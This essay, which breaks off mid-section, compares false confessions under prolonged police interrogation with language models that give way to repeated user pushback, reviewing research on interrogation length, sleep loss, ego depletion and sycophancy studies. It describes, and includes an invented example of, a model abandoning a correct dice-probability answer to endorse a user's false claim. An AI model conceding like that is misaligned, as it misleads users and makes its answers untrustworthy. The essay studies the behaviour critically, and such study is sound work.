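# False Confessions Under Prolonged Interrogation, Compared with Language Models That Give Way to Repeated Pushback

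## What is a false confession, and why compare a language model with a suspect?

A false confession is an admission of an act the person did not commit. Documented cases go back centuries. In the Salem witch trials of 1692, 55 of the accused confessed to witchcraft. In 1819 two brothers in Vermont, Stephen and Jesse Boorn, confessed to killing their sister's husband and were sentenced to death. Stephen was waiting to hang when the supposed victim turned up alive in another state. The research review *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) recounts both cases and adds that most people still find false confessions hard to believe.

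Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do something that looks similar. A model answers a question correctly, the user insists that the answer is wrong, and the model apologises and adopts the user's view. Unlike a suspect, the model is not locked in a room and cannot hope to go home by giving in. Whether the two behaviours are alike in more than appearance depends on what makes people confess.

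### Three types of false confession

The psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman proposed a classification in 1985 that researchers have criticised and refined since, but still use.

A *voluntary* false confession is made without pressure from the police. After Charles Lindbergh's infant son was kidnapped in 1932, about 200 people confessed to the crime. Some people confess falsely for notoriety, or because they cannot tell fact from fantasy, but Kassin and colleagues suspect that the most common motive is to protect the real culprit. In one survey they cite, 17% of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to police, and about half of those said they did it to protect someone else.

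In a *compliant* false confession, a person who still knows they are innocent confesses to end the pressure or to gain something, which may be as little as sleep or a phone call. In 1989, after lengthy interrogations, five teenagers confessed this way to the rape of a jogger in New York's Central Park. They retracted their confessions immediately, but juries still convicted them.

In an *internalized* false confession, the person confessing has come to believe, at least for a time, that they committed the crime. In 1973, interrogators told Peter Reilly, aged 18, that the polygraph was infallible and that he had failed it. He went from doubt to a vivid false memory of killing his mother. Some researchers prefer the word "persuaded" to "internalized", because the belief often fades soon afterwards.

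Voluntary confessions don't require an interrogator, so they matter little for the comparison with models. The other two types can look identical in a transcript, since the suspect says "I did it" in both, and they differ only in whether the suspect believes it.

### How anyone knows a confession is false

Innocent people who retract a confession sound much like guilty people who regret one. Drizin and Leo, in *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (2004), therefore admitted only cases with independent proof when they assembled 125 false confessions from police interrogations. They hold that there are just four ways to prove the point beyond dispute:

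- **The crime never happened.** Three people in Alabama had spent years in prison for killing a newborn when tests showed that the supposed mother could not have had a child. She had undergone a sterilisation.
- **The confessor could not have done it.** Jail records placed three Chicago confessors behind bars at the time of the crimes.
- **The real culprit comes to light.** Christopher Ochoa confessed to a rape and murder in a Texas restaurant in 1988. He went free in 2001, after another man led the authorities to the weapon and his DNA matched the crime scene.
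- **Scientific evidence clears the confessor.** Michael Crowe, 14, and two friends were about to stand trial for the murder of his sister when DNA tests found her blood on a drifter's sweatshirt.

Most false confessions will never meet any of these tests. Usually there was a crime and the confessor could have committed it. Often nobody kept any DNA, and real culprits rarely come forward. Drizin and Leo left out dozens of such confessions, even though they thought most neutral observers would call them false.

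The firmest numbers come from exonerations, in which the legal system clears someone it had convicted. Of the first 250 people whom DNA testing cleared in the United States, 40 (16%) had falsely confessed, according to Garrett (2015), in *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*. The Innocence Project, an American organisation that uses DNA to examine convicts' claims of innocence, reports nearly 30% of DNA exonerations, but it also counts cases in which a codefendant's false confession implicated the exoneree. The National Registry of Exonerations, which covers more than 3,800 American cases of all kinds, counts only the exoneree's own confession and reports 13%. The newest figure comes from Europe, where Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers (2026), in *European exonerations*, found false confessions in 51 of 144 cases (35.4%).

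The nearly threefold gap between the European and American registries may partly reflect how the European cases were collected. Schneider and colleagues point out that all the founders of the European registry specialise in false confessions, so they may have heard of more such cases. They also had to rely on public sources, which over-represent famous crimes, and more than half of their cases are homicides or attempted homicides, where false confessions are more common. The mix of crimes can't explain the whole gap, though, because even among homicides, only 23% of the American registry's cases involve false confessions.

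These percentages measure how often known wrongful convictions involved a false confession, not how likely an innocent suspect is to confess. The registries miss false confessors whom police released before trial, who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and served their time, or who confessed to a store detective or a military investigator. Calculating a true rate would also require a count of all the innocent people police interrogate, which nobody has. Drizin and Leo, and Kassin and colleagues, agree that the real frequency is unknown.

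### An accusatorial interrogation, in order

Drizin and Leo distinguish interviewing, which uses open questions to find out what happened, from interrogation, which American police begin once they presume they know. Accusatorial interrogation is questioning that presumes guilt and aims at a confession. Its best-known form is the Reid technique, which John Reid developed in the 1940s. Hundreds of thousands of investigators have since been taught it.

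Before the interrogation, the investigator conducts a shorter interview of 15 to 20 questions to judge whether the person is lying, watching for signs such as slouching or averted eyes. Kassin and colleagues find that research does not support this method. Since the investigator moves on to interrogation after deciding that the suspect is deceptive, an innocent person who fidgets can end up being interrogated.

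The interrogation takes place in a private room, away from the suspect's family and friends. The investigator begins by flatly asserting that the suspect did it. When the suspect denies this, the investigator interrupts or talks over the denial, and attacks any alibi as inconsistent or impossible. The investigator then cites evidence, such as a fingerprint, an eyewitness or a failed polygraph, which may not exist. American law lets police lie about evidence in most circumstances, and researchers call an interrogator's untrue claim of proof *false evidence*. In the Central Park case, one detective admitted telling a boy, untruthfully, that his fingerprints would be found on the jogger's shorts.

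By now denial is supposed to look hopeless, and the investigator becomes sympathetic, suggesting that the act was an accident or that the victim provoked it. Such excuses are called *minimization*. They make the act seem less serious, which implies leniency without promising it. The investigator then offers a choice between two admissions, with no option to claim innocence. Kassin and colleagues give the example "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?" The investigator develops whichever version the suspect picks into a full account for the suspect to write, sign or repeat on camera.

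Drizin and Leo call this "a gradual yet cumulative process" in which each technique builds on the one before. That may well be right, but manuals and case files can only show the order of events. A suspect who gives in during the ninth hour also heard the accusation in the first, and we can't tell from the file whether the hours wore him down or one particular lie in the eighth hour made him give in. Separating the two explanations takes experiments, and the same uncertainty applies to a model that concedes on the third push.

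### Going along, and taking someone's word for it

Social psychologists have long distinguished two reasons why people agree to something false, using terms from Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). *Normative influence* is pressure to meet other people's expectations, which leads people to go along to earn approval or escape ridicule. *Informational influence* means accepting what others say as evidence about reality. The two usually occur together, but people can also say things they disbelieve in order to fit in, or believe an opponent they have no wish to please.

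Deutsch and Gerard tested this on 101 students with a task from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. Each student heard others answer, then said which of three lines matched a given line in length. In each series of 18 judgments, the others all gave the same plainly wrong answer 12 times. Every student did one series with the lines in view and another from memory, so each had 24 chances to go along with a wrong answer.

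Students who sat face to face with the others made 7.08 errors on average, and those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons made 5.92. In another version, the experimenters kept the partitions but told students that they were a team, and that the five most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. Normative influence raised the average to 12.47 errors, even though the prize was for accuracy. Nearly half of these students mentioned, without being asked, that they felt an obligation to the others.

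The 5.92 errors made behind the partitions are harder to interpret. Asch's students had averaged less than one error when judging alone. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that their own students were treating the other answers as information, which is sensible when three people with normal eyesight all disagree with you. But they conceded that some students had not understood how anonymous they were, so a little social pressure probably contributed to the errors.

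Two further results are relevant to the comparison with models. In the anonymous setting, students who first wrote down their own answer on a sheet they had to sign and hand in averaged only 1.38 errors. Students who started with the harder series, judging the lines from memory, averaged more errors over both series than students who started with the lines in view (5.71 against 4.12). Deutsch and Gerard guessed that giving in once, when unsure, made it easier to give in again.

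Kassin and Wrightsman borrowed from this literature when they classified false confessions. Internalized confessions involve a good deal of informational influence, since the suspect comes to rely on the interrogator to tell him about his own past. Compliant confessions are closer to normative influence, but the fit is loose, because a boy who confesses so he can go home does not necessarily care what the detective thinks of him.

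### What happens when a model gives way

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. It stores what it has learned in its *weights*, a vast set of numbers that its developers adjust during training. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so an argument with a user changes only the *context*, the text of the conversation so far, which the model processes again for each reply. When the model produces its fourth reply, the context holds the question, the three earlier replies and the user's objections to them. A new conversation starts without any of this, unless the product has saved notes and adds them to the new context.

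After teaching the model to predict text, developers also train it on human preferences. People judge which replies they like, and the training makes such replies more likely. People tend to like agreement, and *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that traces *sycophancy* to training on such preferences. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the cost of accuracy. Researchers usually test for it with *pushback*, a message that disputes the model's answer, with or without a reason. One such message and the model's reply make a *round*.

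In an invented example, a user asks for the chance of getting at least one six when rolling two dice, and the model correctly answers 11 in 36. The user writes, "I'm pretty sure it's one in three." The model keeps its answer and explains that adding one sixth to one sixth counts the double six twice. The user writes, "No, it's one in three," and the model replies, "You're right, and I apologise for the confusion. The chance is one in three." The model accepts an answer it has already explained is wrong, although the user has given no argument for it.

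A *concession* is a reply in which the model endorses the user's false claim after pushback. Concessions are much more common on some kinds of question than others. Yang and colleagues had a scripted user push a wrong answer for three rounds on eight current models, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models' last reply endorsed the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about plain facts and 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles. Two of the models, retested with maximum reasoning, conceded on none of the puzzles. The wording of the push can matter too. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, and explicit false pressure changed 15–34%. The models tested there include o3, which is now old.

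Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models could solve the puzzles by themselves. They call it a *flip* when a model abandons a correct answer that it can reach by itself, and *deference* when it follows the user on a question that it cannot reliably solve. Most concessions were deference. On hard puzzles, models gave way in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not solve and in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could. Yang and colleagues liken deference to informational influence and flips to normative influence, the two kinds distinguished in 1955.

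Research on false confessions and research on sycophancy both distinguish being persuaded from giving in to pressure, which seems a better reason to compare them than the apologetic tone of chatbots. But knowing whether a model could have solved a problem does not settle why it gave way. Deutsch and Gerard expected uncertainty to make people more open to both kinds of influence. A model that defers on a puzzle it can't solve may be treating the user's claim as evidence, or its training may simply favour agreement wherever it has no firm answer. When a model abandons an answer it could have got right, it might equally be giving the user's word too much weight as evidence. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes more of the effect to social pressure, which it describes as overriding what the model knows, whether the pressure comes from one authoritative user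 or from a unanimous group.

### The comparison

| Interrogation | Conversation with a model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | Language model | A suspect gets tired and wants to leave |
| Interrogator | User who pushes back | The user may be honestly mistaken, and holds nobody in custody |
| Accusation: "you did it" | Claim that the answer is wrong | An accusation concerns the suspect's own past; the claim is usually about the world |
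| Confession | Concession | A confession can cost decades in prison |
| Belief in one's own guilt | No agreed counterpart; perhaps whether later replies go on relying on the false claim | The weights stay as they were, and a new conversation starts clean |

The comparison in the last row is awkward. With people, the difference between compliant and internalized confessions rests on what the confessor believes, and researchers can at least ask him after he has slept and the detective has gone. If they ask a model in the same conversation, all the pressure is still in its context, while starting a new conversation removes both the pressure and every trace of the concession.

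The same behaviour may have different causes. A suspect may say "I did it" to get some sleep, or because he no longer trusts his memory. A model may write "you're right" because its training rewarded agreement, or because it had no means of checking the user's claim. Which safeguards work depends on the cause. A legal limit on the length of questioning protects suspects if long questioning makes them confess, but a similar limit would not help a model that gives way the first time a user objects.

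## Does long questioning wear people down?

Most researchers who study false confessions think long questioning wears people down. Schneider and colleagues treat as established that people find it harder to resist the longer and more often police question them. In a survey that Kassin and colleagues cite, 98% of confession experts agreed that sleep deprivation lowers people's resistance to influence and impairs complex decisions.

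There is good evidence that tired people are easier to influence and that proven false confessions tend to follow very long interrogations, but much weaker evidence that hours of questioning erode a person's resistance.

### How long interrogations last

Most police interrogations are short. In observational studies from the United States and Britain, the vast majority of sessions lasted about 30 minutes to 2 hours, according to Kassin and colleagues. In a survey, 631 North American investigators put the typical interrogation at 1.6 hours and their longest at 4.2 hours on average. Suspects in another survey estimated about 1.5 hours. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues, 2025) notes that the leading manual of the Reid technique recommends stopping after four hours.

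Drizin and Leo could establish how long the interrogation lasted in 44 of their 125 cases of proven false confession. In those 44 cases, the average was 16.3 hours and the median was 12.

| The interrogation lasted at least | Number of the 44 cases | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 37 | 84% |
| 12 hours | 22 | 50% |
| 24 hours | 5 | 11% |
| 48 hours | 2 | 5% |
| 72 hours | 1 | 2% |

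Later papers often misreport these figures slightly. Kassin and colleagues report 47 timed cases, and Heemskerk and colleagues apply the percentages to all 125 cases.

The original figures are also rough. The two longest cases account for between a sixth and a quarter of all the hours, so the median is a better guide than the mean. Some of the times come from newspaper reports that Drizin and Leo could not verify, and they warn that lawyers sometimes count the whole time in custody as interrogation. The times run from start to finish, so they include breaks. Almost two-thirds of the cases have no time listed, largely because the police hardly ever recorded these interrogations. Journalists are probably more likely to mention an interrogation's length if it took 20 hours than if it took two, so the 44 cases with times probably overrepresent long interrogations.

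The comparison with ordinary interrogations isn't quite fair either. Murder cases make up 81% of the whole collection, and police presumably question murder suspects, guilty or not, for longer than suspected shoplifters.

Still, all this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Only seven of the 44 interrogations took less than six hours, whereas more than 90% of ordinary ones take less than two.

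### Long interrogations select people who resist

Nobody fixes the length of an interrogation in advance. A suspect who confesses after 40 minutes cuts the interrogation short, but the police keep questioning one who holds out, so anyone who confesses in the twelfth hour has already resisted for eleven. Resistance therefore makes interrogations longer, whatever effect long questioning has on the suspect.

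The other difficulty is that Drizin and Leo studied only people who confessed, so their cases can't show how often long questioning leads innocent people to confess. Suppose that 20 innocent people confess after twelve hours of questioning. If another 20 innocent people were questioned for that long without confessing, the confession rate would be 50%, but if 2,000 others were, it would be about 1%. The study would include the same 20 cases either way.

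### The risk in each hour

A useful measure is *per-round risk*, the chance that a person or model that has held out so far gives way in the next round. For an interrogation that lasts all day, counting hours is simpler than counting rounds.

Suppose every innocent suspect has a constant 5% chance of confessing in each hour. The probability of getting through 16 hours without confessing is 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44, so about 56% of suspects confess within that time. If the risk is *p* in each round, the share who have given way after *n* rounds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

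Nobody in this example wears down. A suspect who has reached the sixteenth hour is exactly as likely to survive the next hour as he was at the start. More people confess in long interrogations only because they have more chances to do so, just as someone who keeps rolling a die will eventually roll a six. (It follows that shorter interrogations would produce fewer false confessions even if wearing down were a myth. Stopping after two hours would cut the 56% to 10%.)

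If people do wear down, their risk of confessing should rise over time. If the risk is 1% in the first hour and rises by half a percentage point every hour after that, 54% will have confessed after 16 hours, which is too close to 56% to tell apart in real data.

The average risk can also fall without any individual's risk changing. Suppose half of the suspects are pliable, with a 20% risk of confessing in every hour, and the other half are firm, with a 1% risk. In the first hour the average risk is 10.5%. The pliable suspects soon confess, so firm suspects make up more and more of those who remain. The average risk falls to 3.9% in the ninth hour and 1.7% in the sixteenth. Once again, 56% have confessed by the end.

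| Invented example | Risk in hour 1 | Risk in hour 16 | Confessed by hour 2 | Confessed by hour 8 | Confessed by hour 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 5% | 5% | 10% | 34% | 56% |
| Rising risk | 1% | 8.5% | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Half pliable, half firm | 10.5% | 1.7% | 19% | 45% | 56% |

The three examples end with almost the same result, though they differ a great deal before then. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many innocent people were still holding out at the start of each hour, and nobody has that information for real interrogations.

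A constant risk of confession would produce averages close to the real ones. If the risk were 6% an hour and the police never gave up, confessions would come after 16.7 hours on average, with the median in the twelfth hour. In the 44 real cases, the mean was 16.3 hours and the median was 12.

The spread doesn't fit as well. With a constant hourly risk of 6%, 31% of confessions would come in the first six hours and 23% after the first 24, but the actual shares are 16% and 11%. The shortage of very long cases is easy to explain because police rarely question someone for more than a day. The shortage of short ones could mean that the risk rises over time, or that people seldom recorded how long short interrogations took.

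A falling average risk, as in the mixed example, doesn't prove that individuals stay firm, because each person might be weakening while the most pliable people drop out even faster. A rising average is better evidence of wearing down. Losing the most pliable people can only lower the average, so if it rises, something must have changed for those who remain. That change might still be in the interrogator's tactics, such as a lie he saved for late in the day.

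### A night without sleep

Exhaustion is easier to study than the length of questioning, because experimenters can control how much people sleep. In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016) tested 88 students with a version of the computer-crash procedure, in which experimenters accuse people of pressing a forbidden key.

The students came to the laboratory three times. At the first session, they did tasks on a computer after a warning that pressing the Escape key could destroy valuable data. A staff member watched them, and the key is in a corner of the keyboard, where people are unlikely to hit it by accident. About a week later, the students returned at ten in the evening. Half slept for eight hours in laboratory bedrooms, while staff kept the other half awake all night.

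In the morning, every student read a statement describing what they had done in the laboratory. It falsely claimed that they had pressed Escape during the first session and compromised the data. The experimenters asked them to tick a box confirming that the statement was accurate and to type their name. If a student refused, the experimenters showed them the statement again and repeated the request.

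| | Slept (44 students) | Stayed awake (44 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 (18%) | 22 (50%) |
| Signed at the second request, among those who had refused | 9 of 36 (25%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Signed in all | 17 (39%) | 30 (68%) |

Frenda and colleagues report that the odds of signing at the first request were 4.5 times as high without sleep. Odds are the number who signed divided by the number who refused, which was 22 to 22 for the sleepless students and 8 to 36 for the rested ones. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few students, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 11.8. Odds are also easy to misread as probabilities. Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, write that sleep-deprived people were "five times more likely" to sign, but 50% of the sleepless students signed and 18% of the rested ones did,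 which makes signing 2.75 times as likely. After both requests, the odds were 3.4 times as high and the share who signed was about 1.8 times as high.

The middle row of the table gives the per-round risk at the second request. It rose from 18% to 25% for the rested students and fell from 50% to 36% for the sleepless ones, but the numbers are too small to draw much from either change. Almost all the difference between the groups was present after the first request, when the sleepless group had 14 more signatures than the rested group. After the second request, it had 13 more. So lack of sleep made people more likely to sign at the first request. There is no sign that it made them more likely to give in when asked again, although a single repetition is a weak test.

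Sleepiness also predicted signing. In the morning the students rated their sleepiness on a seven-point scale, and those who chose 6 or 7 had 4.5 times the odds of signing that the others had (coincidentally the same figure as before). Frenda and colleagues suggest that interrogators use such a scale, since it takes only seconds. However, the 4.5 figure pools the two groups, and the students who had been up all night were much sleepier, so it can't show that feeling sleepy matters beyond having missed a night's sleep. Krizan and Curran add that people who have lost sleep don't judge their own impairment very accurately, which is a reason not to rely on a suspect who says he feels fine.

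Sleep loss had a much larger effect on students who had given tempting wrong answers to puzzles at the first session. One of the three puzzles asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Mood didn't differ significantly between students who signed and those who refused. Frenda and colleagues conclude that sleep loss weakens people's ability to foresee consequences, restrain impulses and resist suggestion.

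Failure to read the statement probably doesn't explain the tired students' results. All but two of the 88 students passed a check that they had read it, and excluding those two didn't change the findings.

The statement the students signed was very different from a confession to murder. They did not know what would happen if they signed, and they did not explain how or why they had supposedly pressed the key, although police normally want such an account in a confession. Because nobody had pressed the key, the experiment also can't show how sleep loss affects *diagnosticity*, the rate of true confessions a method produces divided by the rate of false ones. Sleep loss might make guilty people confess more readily too.

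The students were tired from staying up all night in a laboratory, and were then asked twice to sign. The experiment is strong evidence that exhausted people are more likely to sign, but it provides little evidence about whether questioning exhausts them.

Long questioning and sleep loss often go together. Krizan and Curran note that a 16-hour interrogation has to run into the night unless it starts in the morning. Their example is Danial Williams, one of four sailors known as the Norfolk Four, whose false confession to a murder came between five and six in the morning, after 11 hours of interrogation. But a suspect may well be exhausted when he arrives. Almost 20% of investigative interviews take place at night, and in a large American survey of young people, most of those whom police had taken into custody reported at least one sleep problem. A limit on the length of questioning would do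 little for a suspect who had already been up all night.

People may become more likely to incriminate themselves even without losing sleep. In *"Midnight Confessions"*, Scherr, Miller and Kassin (2014) studied people questioned at the wrong time of day for their body clock, such as a night owl early in the morning. Heemskerk and colleagues cite this work as evidence that bad timing alone can have this effect. If that is right, the risk could vary with the time of day during an interrogation, and someone looking only at the number of hours could mistake this variation for the suspect being worn down.

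### Sleep, leading questions and false memories

A tired person might sign a confession because he can't be bothered to argue, or because he is no longer sure what happened. Researchers have examined the second possibility in several studies. Kassin and colleagues cite Mark Blagrove (1996) as finding that sleep deprivation makes people more suggestible to leading questions, which contain an assumption that may be false.

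Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, tested how much false information people take on about something they have seen. Their 58 young adults had either spent eight or five hours a night in bed for a week, or just gone a whole night without sleep. They looked at photographs of two crimes, a car break-in and a robbery. Forty minutes later they read sentences describing the photographs, including 24 that contradicted them. After another 20 minutes they took a multiple-choice test and were told to answer only from what they had seen in the photographs.

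People who had missed a night's sleep chose the false details significantly more often than people who had slept normally. The effect was large, at 0.99 standard deviations. A week of short nights had an effect about half that size. This effect was not statistically significant in the young adults, but it was in a second experiment with 54 adolescents.

Lo and colleagues also asked participants where each answer had come from. A stricter measure counted only the cases where someone chose a false detail and also said it had been in the photographs. On that measure, the sleepless group did not differ significantly from the others. Sleepless participants more often gave the suggested answer, but it is less clear that they more often remembered seeing it, so the paper's title goes further than this result supports.

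Timing makes this hard to apply to suspects. The participants were already short of sleep when they looked at the photographs, and Lo and colleagues think poor sleep had weakened the memories as they formed, leaving them easier to overwrite. A suspect's case is usually different, because he may have been wide awake on the evening of the crime and exhausted only when the police asked him about it.

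Some evidence suggests that tiredness during questioning matters too. Diekelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Sleep loss produces false memories*, had people learn lists of related words such as "night", "dark" and "coal", and later tested whether they wrongly recognised the missing theme word, "black". People who were short of sleep during the test made more of these mistakes. But mixing up related words is quite different from accepting that you have killed somebody.

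The students who signed the statement about the Escape key are closer to the suspect's position. They had supposedly pressed the key in a session a week earlier, before any of them had stayed up all night for the experiment, so the lost sleep can't have weakened the memory as it formed. It must have affected either how well they recalled that session or how they decided whether to sign. The experiment can't separate these two effects, so it doesn't show whether the students believed what they signed.

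### Does resisting use up resistance?

Many researchers who say that interrogation wears people down mean something more specific than lack of sleep. In *Interrogation-related regulatory decline*, Davis and Leo (2012) argue that interrogation exhausts a suspect's self-control, or *self-regulation*, which is the deliberate control of one's thoughts, feelings and behaviour in pursuit of a goal. A suspect needs it to keep denying the accusation when confessing would bring immediate relief. If self-control is a limited supply, every hour of denial uses some of it up, until the suspect stops thinking about prison and confesses to get that relief.

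A later theory, the *biphasic model*, adds an early stage in which the accusation makes suspects alert and more resistant, before their resistance begins a long decline. Under this model, the per-round risk is low at first and rises later.

Both theories draw on research into *ego depletion*, the idea that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control and another does an easy one, then both do a second demanding task. Early studies mostly found that the first group did worse on the second task, and a 2010 meta-analysis supported the idea. Of the large replications that followed, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger et al., 2016) found an average effect close to zero, and *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect* (Dang et al., 2021) found a small one.

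These replications don't refute the claim about interrogations. A short computer task is very different from twelve hours with two detectives, and people might tire over hours even if they don't tire over minutes. But the claim was attractive partly because it seemed to follow from a law of psychology that was considered well established and now looks weak. Evidence for the decline therefore has to come from interrogations themselves.

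Heemskerk and colleagues set out to provide some. They told students that they were working with the local police, and asked them 20 questions about crimes and misdeeds in their past. There were three versions of the interview:

- **Interrogation.** Every time a student denied something, the interviewer asked 32 tedious, repetitive questions. Students could avoid these by admitting to the behaviour, but believed that if they admitted a lot they would have to meet a police officer.
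- **Questions only.** Each student in this group got the same repetitive questions, at the same points, as a partner in the interrogation group. Their own answers made no difference, and nobody mentioned a meeting with the police.
- **Control.** Students simply answered the 20 questions.

This design is clever because it separates long questioning from the strain of choosing between more questions now and trouble later. After the interview, the students tried to solve ten unsolvable anagrams. The experimenters used the time students spent trying as a measure of how much self-control they had left.

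In the first experiment, with 154 students, the interrogation group gave up after 8.8 minutes on average, the questions-only group after 10.0 and the control group after 11.8. In the second experiment, the questions were about more serious behaviour, and the corresponding averages for those who did the anagrams afterwards were 8.3, 10.0 and 10.2 minutes. Both experiments showed a statistically significant trend across the three groups, in the order Heemskerk and colleagues had predicted. They conclude that pressure and fatigue together wear down self-control.

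The part about fatigue is doubtful. When three groups are of similar size, a test for a linear trend practically compares only the first and last groups, so it can be significant even if the middle group is no different from one of the others. In the second experiment, the questions-only group persisted almost exactly as long as the control group. Even after Heemskerk and colleagues combined both experiments, the difference between these two groups was not significant (*p* = 0.15), so long questioning by itself had no demonstrable effect.

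The combination of long questioning and a choice with unpleasant consequences did have an effect (*p* = 0.001, again with the experiments combined). There is also a hint that the choice was what mattered. The interrogation group gave up about a minute and a half sooner than the questions-only group, which was asked the same questions. This difference was not significant among all the students (*p* = 0.08). It became significant only after the researchers excluded those who had guessed the purpose of the repetitive questions or the police meeting (*p* = 0.04), so I would not put much weight on it.

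The second experiment also tested whether people who start out depleted give in more easily. Half of the students did the impossible anagrams before the interview instead of after it. In the interrogation group, these students admitted to an average of 4.4 of the 20 behaviours, compared with 5.1 for those who did the anagrams afterwards. The theory predicts more admissions from the depleted students, but they made slightly fewer, and the difference was not significant.

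Heemskerk and colleagues suggest that the anagrams did not matter enough to the students to drain them, since people may save their effort for things with real consequences. That is possible, but they also use the same anagrams to measure how drained people are after an interview. The effect was smaller in the second experiment, even though the questions were more serious, and they suggest that the higher stakes may have put students on the alert, which fits the biphasic model. If higher stakes can either drain people faster or help them resist the pressure, the theory is hard to prove wrong.

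A student who has just answered hundreds of pointless questions, and who may have to meet a police officer, might give up on an anagram because they want to leave rather than because their self-control is depleted. The experiment also did not measure false confessions, because nobody knew which admissions were true.

Heemskerk and colleagues cite some more direct evidence that long questioning wears people down. In earlier experiments on students' past misdeeds, prolonged questioning made people more inclined to escape an immediate nuisance at the risk of trouble later. This is consistent with the risk of giving way rising from one round to the next, on the scale of a laboratory interview.

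### The hours nobody has tested

No laboratory seems to have accused volunteers of something for even six hours, and 37 of the 44 timed false confessions took longer than that. The median was 12 hours, the average was 16.3, and the most extreme cases took two to four days. Experimenters have kept people awake for that long, but they have not spent the time interrogating them. Frenda and colleagues kept students up all night and then made two requests. Lo and colleagues accused nobody. Heemskerk and colleagues did question people repetitively, but they say their results may reflect only short or low-pressure interrogations.

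The reason is mostly ethical, as no university is likely to approve a realistic 16-hour interrogation of innocent students. But researchers could fill some gaps without one. They could repeat the same accusation five, ten or twenty times to rested and sleep-deprived people, and count how many of those still holding out give way at each repetition. This would separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of repetition.

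Isolation would remain a problem, since a suspect questioned for twelve hours has spent that time away from anyone on his side. Kassin and colleagues cite an experiment in which physical stress raised people's blood pressure and stress hormones more when they were alone than when they had a supportive companion. Long custody combines isolation with lost sleep and repeated accusation, and their effects cannot be separated using the case files.

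Heemskerk and colleagues expect the decline in self-control to be much larger in real interrogations than in their own. They may be right. Krizan and Curran report that the effects of sleep loss on alertness, emotion and self-control grow as people lose more sleep, so the sixteenth hour is probably harder than the first for someone who has been up all night. But they say that the degree of fatigue it takes to produce false admissions "remains to be established". There isn't even a rough estimate of how many hours of questioning it would take, apart from the effect of lost sleep.

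## Why do people who know they are innocent confess?

Exhaustion can't fully explain false confessions, because 39% of the rested students in the experiment by Frenda and colleagues also signed one. People can know they are innocent and still decide that confessing is the better option.

### A cost now against a cost later

A suspect who keeps denying the accusation immediately faces more questions and more hours in the room. Confessing may have far worse consequences, but they come later, and perhaps he thinks he can take the confession back. People generally give less weight to an outcome the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call *temporal discounting*. Farrugia (2025), in *False Confessions*, describes how interrogators exploit this by presenting confession as the way out of the room while playing down the charges that may follow. Kassin and colleagues add that children,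 adolescents and people under stress are especially prone to prefer immediate rewards.

A rough inequality captures the decision. A suspect is tempted to confess when

*C* > *d* × *r* × *L*

Here *C* is the harm to the suspect from continuing to deny, *L* is the harm from a conviction, *r* is his estimate of how much a confession would raise the chance of conviction, and *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to later harm.

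Suppose that more questioning would cost him 10 units and a conviction 100. He thinks a confession would raise the chance of conviction by 50 percentage points, and he gives later costs 30% of their full weight. Confessing then costs 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 units, which is more than 10, so he keeps denying. Any of several changes could reverse his decision:

| Invented example | Cost of denying | Discounted cost of confessing | Decision |
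|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 15 | Deny |
| Minimization makes the punishment seem half as bad | 10 | 7.5 | Confess |
| False evidence makes conviction seem likely anyway, so confessing adds only 15 points | 10 | 4.5 | Confess |
| Lost sleep halves the weight of later costs | 10 | 7.5 | Confess |
| The suspect realises that the questioning will go on all night | 20 | 15 | Confess |

No suspect does this calculation, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. But it shows that a suspect can make a compliant confession without their resistance wearing down. A lie about a fingerprint could make confessing seem the better option in the first ten minutes, or the balance could shift a little every hour until confessing seems better in the tenth.

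Stephanie Madon and colleagues tested whether immediate consequences outweigh later ones. They asked students about past crimes and misdeeds. For some students, denying something led immediately to a series of repetitive questions, while admitting it made a later meeting with a police officer more likely. For others, the experimenters swapped the consequences, so admissions led to the questions and denials made the meeting more likely. Students in both groups shifted towards whichever answer avoided the questions, so the tedious questioning didn't simply make them more honest.

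Like the interviews by Heemskerk and colleagues, these experiments did not measure false confessions. The stakes were also small, since participants chose between boredom now and an awkward meeting later. The experiments make the decision account plausible, but they can't show that an innocent person would accept a murder conviction to end a night of questioning.

Some suspects do seem to lose sight of what a confession will cost. Kassin and colleagues describe Brendan Dassey, a young man in Wisconsin whose interrogators told him that what happened was not his fault. Shortly after agreeing to confess to murder, he asked whether he would be back at school in time for a project. (His confession is disputed rather than proven false, and he went to prison for the crime.)

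### Guilty and innocent people in the same experiment

The forbidden-key procedure usually involves only innocent people, and pressing a key is careless rather than deliberate. In *True and false confessions to an intentional act*, Russano therefore designed a procedure in which some participants had deliberately done something wrong.

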